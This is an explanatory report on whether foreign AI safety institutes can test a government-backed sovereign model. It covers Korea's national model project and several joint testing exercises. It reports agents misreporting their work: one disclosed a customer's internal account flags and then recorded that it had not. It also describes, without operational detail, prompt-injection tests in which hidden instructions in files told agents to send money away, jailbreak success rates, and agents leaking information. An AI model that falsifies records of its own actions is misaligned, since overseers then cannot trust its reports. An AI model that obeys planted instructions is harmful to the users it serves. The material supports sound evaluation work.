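# Foreign safety institutes testing another state's sovereign AI model

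## Sovereign models, safety institutes and the access a tester needs

A sovereign AI model is one that a government funds or sponsors so that its country does not depend on foreign developers. A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, mainly for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Many governments now fund sovereign models, but far fewer have an institute that could test one. A safety institute from another country (the visiting evaluator) could do some of the missing testing if the country behind the model (the host state) agreed to work with it. Whether the evaluator needs that agreement depends on what the host has done with its model, as South Korea's programme shows.

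### South Korea's national model

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched its national AI foundation model project in June 2025. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which companies and agencies build products. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the ministry wanted a model with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry spent around 200 billion won ($136 million) on graphics processors, datasets and research staff. Five consortia, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, LG AI Research and NC AI, showed their first models at the end of December 2025. The teams were to be evaluated twice a year, with one eliminated each time until two remained, according to The Korea Times' *Consortia unveil models for national AI project*.

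Officials have given several reasons for the spending. At a briefing in December 2025, President Lee Jae-myung asked whether the goal was AI that everyone could benefit from or sovereign AI itself. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, answered that the ministry wanted an independent model first and would then build public services on it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Presents Work Plan to Presidential Office*. By July 2026 Bae was talking more about security. The minister argued that leading models were becoming strategic assets and that governments would tighten their control over them: "They're almost like nuclear weapons." Lee (2026), in *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*, also reports Bae's observation that the United States had moved from open models towards closed ones and that China might follow. A government that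 expects to lose access to foreign models has a reason to pay for its own, even if the foreign ones are better.

The first cut, on 15 January 2026, depended on what makes a model a country's own. The ministry dropped two teams, Naver Cloud and NC AI, instead of the one it had planned. Naver Cloud's entry used open-source video and audio encoders, which turn pictures and sound into numbers a language model can process, and Naver had left their weights unchanged. Weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter it. Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) quotes Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung, who saw no licensing problem but said that the project required designing and training from scratch. A team could start from open-source components only if it wiped the weights and retrained with its own data. Naver replied that it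 had its own encoder and that the borrowed part was a minor share of the whole. The ministry received this explanation after the evaluation had started and did not take it into account.

Motif Technologies, which joined late to fill a vacant place, was narrowly eliminated on 18 August 2026. Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research remain, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Selects Upstage, SK Telecom, and LG AI* (2026). The ministry expects to pick the two finalists in February 2027.

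### Open weights, closed weights and permission

Anybody can download an open-weight model. A closed-weight model stays on its owner's computers, and outsiders can access it only through the owner. The Korean idea of sovereignty allows either kind. Ryu's test concerned where the weights came from, so a team that passed could publish them or keep them private.

In its 2026 work plan, the ministry promised to release the national models in stages as open source, and all four teams in the second round put their weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The licences differ, according to *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (서, 2026, in Korean). SK Telecom and LG use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute a model, including for profit. Upstage asks that derived models carry its "Solar" name. Motif allows free use only for personal, educational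 and non-commercial research purposes, and a foreign safety institute's testing would probably count as non-commercial research.

A safety institute in London or Singapore can therefore download LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 and test it without asking Seoul. It would need serious hardware, because the model's 750 billion parameters (individual weights) take up about 750 gigabytes of memory even at one byte each. An outsider who gets the weights on the same day as everybody else cannot test the model before its public release, and nobody can recall the copies already in circulation if the results are alarming. The weights also contain no record of the training data or the choices the developers made.

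서 (2026) reports in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* that the ministry commissioned Artificial Analysis, a private benchmarking company, to score the second-round models. The company's index supplied 25 of the 100 points. Motif had the highest index score, 47, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. The index combines nine tests, including coding, banking tasks and scientific reasoning, and none of them measures whether a model could help with an attack. The ministry did ask an outsider to examine its national models, but the outsider was a company and the weights were already public.

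Two further Korean projects may turn out differently. The first is the security model that Bae announced in July 2026. The ministry plans to build it by further training existing Korean models on security data and examples of software vulnerabilities, and to use it first in the public sector. The second is a much larger frontier programme, due to start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money. Bae told the National Assembly that this programme would help the country respond to cybersecurity threats, while the older sovereign model project would bring Korean models closer to the open-weight models in use worldwide (Lee 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The state plans to take an equity stake, perhaps through a special purpose company, and the ministry names national security needs among the programme's aims (Nam 2026,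 *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

The officials quoted in these reports do not commit to publishing or withholding the weights. A model built to find software vulnerabilities is an obvious candidate for staying closed, because attackers could use it too. If Korea kept it closed, foreign institutes would need an invitation to test it, though they can test some of the government's other sovereign models without one.

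### What safety institutes do, and what they cannot demand

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes these three as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and "no regulatory powers". They mainly evaluate models by giving them tasks in areas such as cyber, chemical and biological misuse and measuring how far the models get. They also do research, help write standards and work with their counterparts abroad. The British body was renamed the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has replaced the original US institute.

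Unlike the other early bodies, the European Union's AI Office both evaluates models and regulates the AI market across the Union, so it can impose requirements on developers who sell there. That power would be of little use with a model that a non-European government built for its own ministries and never offered in Europe.

Everywhere else in that early group, testers got access because the developer agreed to it. Korea's institute, which opened in November 2024, works in much the same way. After a visit, 정 (2026), in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, reported that it tests new Korean and foreign models for risks in cybersecurity, national security and the independent behaviour of AI agents. It tested 42 models between January 2025 and April 2026, but until June 2026 it had published little more than their names and the kinds of test it ran. 이 (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델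 성적표 공개 기조로*, reports that its director, Kim Myung-joo, promised to publish as much as possible from then on, unless the company concerned refuses. People in the industry attribute some of the earlier silence to worry about exposing the gap between the national models and the big foreign ones. Since a domestic institute has to be this careful with its own country's developers, a foreign one is unlikely to have an easier time.

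On 21 November 2024, in San Francisco, ten institutes founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the network's *Mission Statement* (2024), they agreed to work together on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The statement is loosely worded on testing. It says the work "may include" joint testing exercises, which members have since run, and sharing results from domestic evaluations "as appropriate", but it doesn't commit any member to giving another access to a model.

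A year later, after a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the Network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its membership stayed the same, and Britain took the new post of Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a sharper focus on the science of measurement.

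Under British coordination, the Network has mostly produced shared evaluation methods. The UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists points on which members agree, including that evaluators should set clear objectives, make their work repeatable in principle, and allow for different languages and cultures. It leaves open what evaluators should share and what they should withhold. By the time members met in Seoul in July 2026, they had finished a first guidance document, aimed at third-party evaluators. The UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guidance, which covers choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, drawing out a model's abilities, and logging and debugging tests. Shared methods should make a host state more willing to accept a foreign tester, since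 it would know roughly what the tester was going to do, but they do not give the tester a right to test the model.

### Levels of access

A host that agrees to testing must still decide how much access to give the tester. The four broad levels are listed here from least to most exposing for the owner.

1. Through the public interface, the tester uses the model as a customer would, on a website or through a programming interface, with all refusals and filters working. This shows what an ordinary user could get out of the model and how well the safeguards stand up to trickery.
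2. Through a safeguards-off interface, the tester still sends requests over a network to the owner's computers, but the owner has disabled the refusals and filters. This shows what the model can do on dangerous tasks when nothing blocks the answer.
3. In supervised work on the owner's premises, the tester's staff sit in the owner's building and use the owner's machines while the owner's staff look on. Depending on what the owner opens up, they can learn how the developers trained the model, how they guard it, and whether the version under test is the one that people will really use.
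4. With a copy of the weights, the tester runs the model on its own machines, out of the owner's sight. It can examine the model's internal workings and retrain it, and so find out what a thief or a hostile buyer could make of it.

Access to a model with its safeguards off, beyond the public interface, matters a great deal for elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model is capable of through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. If a model declines to explain how to alter a virus, a tester on the public interface cannot tell whether the model cannot answer or its safeguards are blocking the answer. The two possibilities call for very different precautions, particularly if someone might later steal the model and remove the safeguards.

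On-site evaluation has had the most public attention lately, in connection with private companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter signed in September 2026 by more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations. The signatories call on every frontier AI company to host independent evaluators who would examine training, deployment and oversight as well as the models. They say evaluators should keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose their methods and the access they had. A company can accept such terms with some hurt pride, but a government that accepted them would be letting officials of another state work inside a national project and publish whatever they concluded.

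The list is ordered by how much each level of access exposes the owner, but the tester does not always learn more at each step. A copy of the weights allows the deepest study of the model itself, but testers on the owner's premises may see training records that the weights would not reveal. For example, an institute that downloads K-EXAONE 2.0 has the weights but may know less about how LG trained it than a visitor to LG's offices. The information that could leak from either side also changes from level to level.

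### The question

A foreign institute can test a published sovereign model, though doing so raises questions of timing, hardware and skill. Closed models are harder, and nobody appears to have documented a foreign government test of a closed, state-backed model. The nearest evidence concerns published models, which needed no permission to test, and closed models owned by private American companies, where outside testers gained, lost and regained access during 2026.

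The question is whether a government that has funded or sponsored a closed-weight model would let another government's safety institute test it for dangerous abilities. The host state is free to refuse. If it agreed, what level of access would it grant, and on what terms?

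## Joint testing exercises between safety institutes

The Network's members have tested AI models together three times since the autumn of 2024, and two of them, Singapore and South Korea, have also run a joint test of their own. In these exercises, officials from several countries put the same questions to the same model and compared results. They are about the closest publicly documented examples of foreign evaluators at work, though the published reports do not mention any government offering a model that it had funded. The reports do discuss in detail the more basic problem that two competent institutes can test the same model and get different results.

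### The 2024 pilot

The US, UK and Singapore institutes ran a pilot in October and November 2024, in time for the founding meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes the exercise as a proof of concept, intended to learn how to test jointly rather than to discover anything new about Llama. Other Network members gave input and discussed the results but did not run tests.

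The teams used public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. GSM8K consists of school maths word problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. Neither tests for dangerous abilities, and the organisers acknowledged that both were probably too easy for a model of this kind. This hardly mattered because the exercise was a rehearsal.

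On the maths test, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples before each question and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but their first scores differed by more than five percentage points.

| | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K), first score, % | 89.9 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| Maths (GSM8K), after shared debugging, % | 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
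| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0), F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| Prompt used for reading comprehension | four examples, basic instructions | no examples, basic instructions | no examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

To find out why their scores differed, the teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to two settings: how each team's software extracted the final answer from the model's reply, and the maximum length of that reply. If the limit cuts the reasoning short, or the software extracts the wrong number, the scorer marks correct arithmetic as wrong. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2, although Llama's arithmetic ability had not changed. The British and American scores stayed 1.6 points apart, with margins of error that did not overlap, but the teams regarded the results as aligned.

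The reading scores differed without any such bug. They are F1 scores, which combine how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer the model gives. The American team had the model reason before answering and spent extra time refining its prompts, and it scored almost ten points higher than the British team. Both scores are fair, but the British one is closer to what a casual user would get from the model, and the American one is closer to the best the model can do. Someone looking for help with a weapon would have every reason to refine the prompts, so the higher score is normally the relevant one for dangerous abilities.

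Suppose a host state's institute tests a closed sovereign model on questions about handling dangerous viruses and reports a score of 73. A visiting evaluator whose alarm threshold is 80 might feel reassured. With its own prompts, however, it might have measured 83 on the same model and questions, even if neither institute lied or made a mistake. A government therefore can't simply copy another institute's score into its own risk assessment. It would need to know the prompts, worked examples, length limits and scoring code, and would want to read at least some of the transcripts.

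The three pilot teams could share everything with one another because Llama was public and school arithmetic is harmless. With a closed sovereign model, the logs belong to the host, and transcripts from a test on viruses may be dangerous to share. A host state would be most reluctant to repeat the pilot's most useful step, which was reading the raw output together.

The teams also discussed precautions that take fewer resources, such as registering an experiment's design before running it, agreeing in advance on how to report negative results, and publishing a range of scores across different prompts instead of a single figure.

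### Ten languages and two published models

In the pilot, the American team had also tested Llama in fourteen languages and found that it did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Members thought that native speakers would make such tests fairer, and the Network took up the idea in its next exercise. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) presented the first results at the Paris summit in February. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the work, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The US helped analyse the cybersecurity tests, but the full report does not list it as a participant.

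The models were Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Gemma 2, from Google, both open-weight. Of the developers whose models were tested in these exercises, Mistral is the closest to a national champion. France took part, but its government did not need to offer the model because Mistral had already released it.

The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), describes a set of 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). Members translated them into nine other languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran all the tests, and Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese ones on their own set-ups to see how much the computing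 environment mattered. A third model then judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language judged the same answers by hand.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though results in every language were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks and strongest for intellectual property. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions.

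Results looked broadly comparable across languages in the automatic judge's marks, but human reviewers who read the answers found discrepancies, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. An institute in London that tested a Korean or Kenyan sovereign model with an English-speaking team and an automatic judge could easily miss such discrepancies. It would need help from people in the host state, which would give the host some influence over the test but also a reason to take part.

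The human marking also had weaknesses. Most languages had few reviewers, each reported result comes from a single run, and annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

The UK led a smaller cybersecurity strand, which tested only Mistral Large. One test was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The other was an internal French benchmark of 13,000 prompts, which the UK ran ten times. This time the members agreed on prompts beforehand and used a single testing tool, the UK's open-source Inspect, and the review went faster than in the pilot.

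France let foreign partners use a private test, even though such a test loses much of its value if developers see the questions, because they can train their models on them, deliberately or not. Members do not always share this much. In a post that UK AISI summarised in July 2026, Canada's institute argued for maximum transparency among evaluators but made an exception for sensitive data, including cyber test sets. Still, sharing a test it wrote itself is a modest risk for a government compared with opening a closed national model.

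Vij and colleagues name the models as Mistral Large and Gemma 2 but report the scores under "Model A" and "Model B" without revealing which is which. The Network also warned readers not to treat the results as a verdict on whether either model was safe or fit for release. The stakes were low because Mistral and Google are private companies and anyone could download both models. A government whose own model was being tested would presumably want at least as much discretion.

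### Agents, judges and anonymous models

The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools such as email or a web browser. The Network published the results in July 2025, alongside a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). A detailed report came out with them, and its contributors posted it again in January 2026 as *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). It lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The US is not on the list, and the report does not explain why. The cyber testers did use an American version of Cybench that CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, had put online. The US was also still in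 the Network, and CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, according to NIST (2026).

Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It tested two agents, a larger closed-weight one (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B), on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tools were simulated, so the agents could do no real damage. Some tasks were plainly criminal, and the agent passed if it refused. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger, and the agent passed if it did not carry it out. The remaining tasks were innocent but vague or risky, and the agent had to finish them safely or ask a question. Two other models, C (closed-weight) and D (open-weight), acted as judges.

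The table gives pass rates according to the human markers, followed by how often each judge disagreed with them. Where it shows two disagreement figures, the first is for fraud and the second for leaks.

| Language | Agent A passed, % | Agent B passed, % | Judge C disagreed, % | Judge D disagreed, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57 | 24 | 12 / 20 | 16 / 34 |
| French | 51 | 35 | 10 / 20 | 14 / 34 |
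| Kiswahili | 51 | 20 | 30 / 45 | 38 / 45 |
| Hindi | 48 | 26 | 27 / 25 | 44 / 52 |
| Farsi | 47 | 21 | 22 overall | 27 overall |
| Korean | 40 | 20 | 9 / 25 | 16 / 28 |
| Telugu | about 33 | about 14 | 35 to 40 | 35 to 40 |

The Japanese and Mandarin teams reported their results by type of task. In Japanese, Model A passed 44 percent of the criminal tasks, 58 percent of the tasks with hidden instructions and 72 percent of the vague tasks. Model B passed 27, 13 and 35 percent, respectively. In Mandarin, Model A refused 38 percent of the fraud requests, compared with 56 percent in English.

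Averaged over all languages, Model A passed about 46 percent of tasks and Model B about 23 percent. These low pass rates reflect both caution and competence, because an agent failed if it refused an innocent request or if it tried to help but could not work the tools. In English, about 30 percent of the innocent tasks failed at the execution stage. The Canadian team, which marked the Farsi answers, found that on innocent users' tasks both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The team suspected that the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe in that language as they improved. A host state could therefore mistake a weak national model's inability to follow instructions for safety.

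Even the English baseline varies between teams. The Canadian team puts Model A's English pass rate at 57.1 percent, the Korean team at 59.5 and the French team at 60. The differences are small, but the teams had the same transcripts and the same marking guide.

The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that automated judges and humans disagreed, on average, about 23 percent of the time for Model C and 28 percent for Model D. The judges were usually too lenient. In one task, they mistook an instruction to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one for an ordinary transfer. In Mandarin, however, they were stricter than the humans. Disagreement there on leaks reached 52 percent for Model C and 65 percent for Model D, partly because the Australian team that marked the answers had set aside many as impossible to assess, which the judges could not do.

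With that much disagreement, an institute that could not afford human markers would misjudge a large share of its results. A country without its own institute would want to know who did the marking when it reads another country's report.

The UK led the cybersecurity strand and ran the tests with the EU AI Office and Australia on two open-weight models, labelled E and F. The agents had ten attempts at each task in Cybench and in Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. In one baseline run, Model E succeeded in about 68 percent of Intercode attempts and 10 percent of Cybench attempts, and Model F in about 57 and 8 percent, respectively. The teams then changed one setting at a time to see how each affected the results.

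Most changes the testers made had little effect. For example, doubling Model E's length limit barely changed its success rate on Cybench, even though the model had hit the limit in about 81 percent of its failed attempts. In the pilot, a length limit had lowered a score, so testers have to check each time whether the limit affects the result.

Faults in the tests distorted the results more. One task told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the computing environment in 13 percent of Model E's failed Intercode attempts and 40 percent of Model F's. A stronger model might have worked around these faults. They make a model look less capable of hacking than it is, which is a worse error in a safety test than overestimating it.

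Seah and colleagues withheld the names of all six models in these two strands, so outsiders can't confirm where the models came from or repeat the tests on them. They do not describe any special arrangement with the owners of the closed models, and nothing in the report suggests that a government submitted a model. The report is also inconsistent about the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. According to the detailed analysis, higher temperatures lowered Model E's performance and left Model F largely unaffected. The summary of key findings and the UK institute's own account swap the two models. The detailed figures favour the first version, since Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39 percent between the lowest and highest temperatures. If the models were named, a reader with the hardware could rerun the tests to resolve the discrepancy.

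### Singapore and South Korea

For their own exercise, Singapore and South Korea each built a complete set of testing software, called a pipeline, and ran the same tasks through both. A host state might want its own institute and a foreign one to test a model separately and compare the results, and this exercise came closer to that than the Network's did. The two countries tested whether agents leak information during everyday work with no attacker involved. For example, an agent might have to schedule a meeting with another firm without passing on the notes about possibly suing it.

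The Singapore and Korean institutes reported a first round of joint testing in January 2026, with 11 tasks and three models whose names they withheld. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that the best model was fully correct and fully safe in 39.4 percent of Singapore's runs and 8.2 percent of Korea's. Both institutes ranked the three models in the same order, and they attributed the gap in scores to differences in set-up and in the software around the model.

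The institutes refined the tests and repeated the exercise with 12 tasks, six written by each side, and a new line-up of two large closed models (A and B) and a large open one (C). Each institute ran every task ten times on every model. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) gives the full results. The table shows the share of runs in which an agent met every correctness and safety criterion.

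| Tasks written by | Model | Singapore's pipeline, % | Korea's pipeline, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7 | 15.0 |
| Singapore | B | 58.3 | 35.0 |
| Singapore | C | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Korea | A | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| Korea | B | 36.4 | 31.7 |
| Korea | C | 19.2 | 18.3 |

Five of the six pairs are within five points of each other. The exception is Model B on Singapore's tasks, where the gap is more than 23 points, mainly because the model completed the tasks correctly more often in Singapore's environment. It was fully safe in every one of Singapore's runs and in 98.3 percent of Korea's. If the institutes had published only the combined figure, a reader might have concluded that they disagreed about how safe the model was.

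The pipelines differed in several ways that could affect whether an agent finished. Singapore simulated the user in an ordinary conversation, while Korea's agents had to call a tool to ask the user anything. Singapore's agents worked with local imitations of services, while Korea's used some live ones, including a real Slack workspace. The cut-offs also differed, and Singapore excluded 17 runs on the Korean tasks that exceeded its limit. Korea's pipeline had more runs in which the agent never reached the risky step. For Model C on the Korean tasks, 19.1 percent of the safety checks in Korea's pipeline had nothing to assess, compared with 2.5 percent in Singapore's.

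The results agree closely elsewhere partly because both sides used the same closed model, D, to play the user and to mark the results against the same written criteria. An error in D's marking could therefore appear in both sets of results. People checked a tenth of the runs, and their marks matched D's on 99.3 percent of criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6 percent in Korea's, far better than in the Network's agent exercise. Baek and colleagues attribute this to the use of narrow factual questions, such as whether an email contained a particular kind of password, instead of broad ones about whether the agent had behaved safely.

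The results also show why correctness and safety need separate scores. In one task, a pushy customer demanded details about a supplier. In Singapore's runs, Models A and C did everything the task required but were never fully safe, because they also gave away information they should have withheld. In another task, an agent told a customer about the internal warning flags on the customer's account, then recorded that it had not revealed them.

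The institutes reached all three models through programming interfaces, as a paying customer might. Baek and colleagues do not say who owned the models. Model C, which is open-weight, could in principle be one of South Korea's national models, but nothing in the report suggests that it is. The two institutes had a working partnership and two tested pipelines, but they used them on models that either institute could have tested alone.

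### From shared methods to a sensitive model

These exercises could give a host state considerable reassurance about method. Institutes with different software can agree on prompts and criteria in advance, find each other's bugs and, with enough work, get most of their figures to within a few points of each other. They can also do this for over a year without publishing anything that embarrasses a model's owner. If a visiting evaluator and a host institute had practised together, the host would know which tests to expect and could run them itself first.

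The exercises are much weaker evidence about whether a government would open a closed model to foreign testers. Every model named in the reports was already public. The unnamed closed models were either available through an interface or described without any mention of special access. The reports do not describe anyone switching off a closed model's safeguards or working on an owner's premises. The tasks dealt with fraud, leaks and standard hacking puzzles, which are less sensitive than the weapons questions that would worry a government. Members committed staff time and, in France's case, risked a private test, but they did not have to risk a national secret.

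The joint exercises were meant to compare testing methods. Open-weight models suit that purpose better than sovereign ones because every institute can run them on its own machines without negotiating access. The organisers had little reason to ask for a sovereign model, and the reports contain no such request. The absence of sovereign models therefore does not show that governments refused to provide them. Members have since planned more shared guidance, particularly on testing agents. The UK and US have also jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, but it was open-weight too.

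## Government tests of other countries' published models

Kimi K3 is one of several Chinese models that American, British and Japanese institutes have tested since 2025. The institutes did not need to ask for access because the developers had already published the weights or opened the model to customers. The models were developed by the companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, so they are not sovereign in the way that South Korea's are. However, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report hostile to Chinese AI, finds "state policy and capital" behind China's open-weight releases.

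CAISI has run most of these tests. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. NIST has since renamed it, and its page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but it did most of the work described here as CAISI.

A tester of a published model needs very little from its developer. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It did not use Z.ai's interface, so Z.ai could not see the questions or change the model between tests.

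### CAISI's evaluations, from DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

CAISI published its first results on 30 September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models.

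Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. CAISI (2025) judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1 each solved 40 percent of the tasks in Cybench, the set of hacking exercises that the Network also used, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent. CAISI also found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26 percent of the time in Chinese and 7 percent in English, so an English-only test would have missed the higher rate in Chinese.

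In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. The table gives some of CAISI's scores, as percentages of tasks solved, and the overall ability score CAISI calculated from the full set.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
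| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Competition maths (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Overall ability score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

DeepSeek's V4 matches or nearly matches Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in science and maths but falls well behind on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. PortBench is CAISI's own private test, and the ARC-AGI-2 questions are not public either, so DeepSeek cannot have trained on them. That probably makes these two tests a fairer measure of general ability than public ones, but nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench. CAISI ran only some of the hacking tasks and estimated V4's results on the rest statistically.

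GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished testing it on 8 July and found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, an American model six months older. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working attacks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained-in refusals in place, although anyone with the weights can remove them. It acknowledged that its safeguard results were therefore a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The open weights would have allowed a more thorough test.

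UK AISI separately tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with its own tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the two models four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking ability, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, and CAISI also placed its hacking ability at that level. The agreement is reassuring because the two institutes used mostly different tests.

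### How CAISI calculates an overall ability score

CAISI combines benchmark results using item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the AI models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. Averaging percentages across benchmarks would treat an easy test and a hard one alike.

CAISI uses the simplest version. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

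p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has an even chance of solving the task. The chance approaches certainty as ability rises above difficulty. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit every model's results on every task. Tasks that only strong models solve get high difficulty estimates, and models that solve hard tasks get high ability estimates. In the V4 evaluation, CAISI weighted five subject areas equally, and weighted the benchmarks within each area equally.

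CAISI then rescales the scores so that every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4, so its odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. To express a gap in months, CAISI looks for an older American model of similar ability. V4's closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

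The method treats ability as one quantity, so it describes uneven models badly. V4 is close to the frontier in maths and far behind in hacking, and its score of 800 falls between the two. A government worried about one danger would learn more from the results for that subject. For this reason, CAISI fits a separate scale for hacking ability, which includes Kimi K3.

An ability estimate is more precise when the model attempts more tasks and when those tasks are neither far too easy nor far too hard for it. If every task were pass/fail and perfectly matched to the model's ability, the 95 percent margin of error would be about ±106 points with 41 tasks and about ±40 with 285, the number in CTF-Archive-Diamond. Real tasks match less well, so real margins are usually wider.

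### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. The testers could not yet download the model and presumably used it through a hosted service.

One of the two tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that contains 41 known security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can. Scores rise with the power of the attack, from crashing the program, through reading and writing its memory, to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any code. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24 percent. It reached arbitrary code execution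 on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable American models reached it on about 20.

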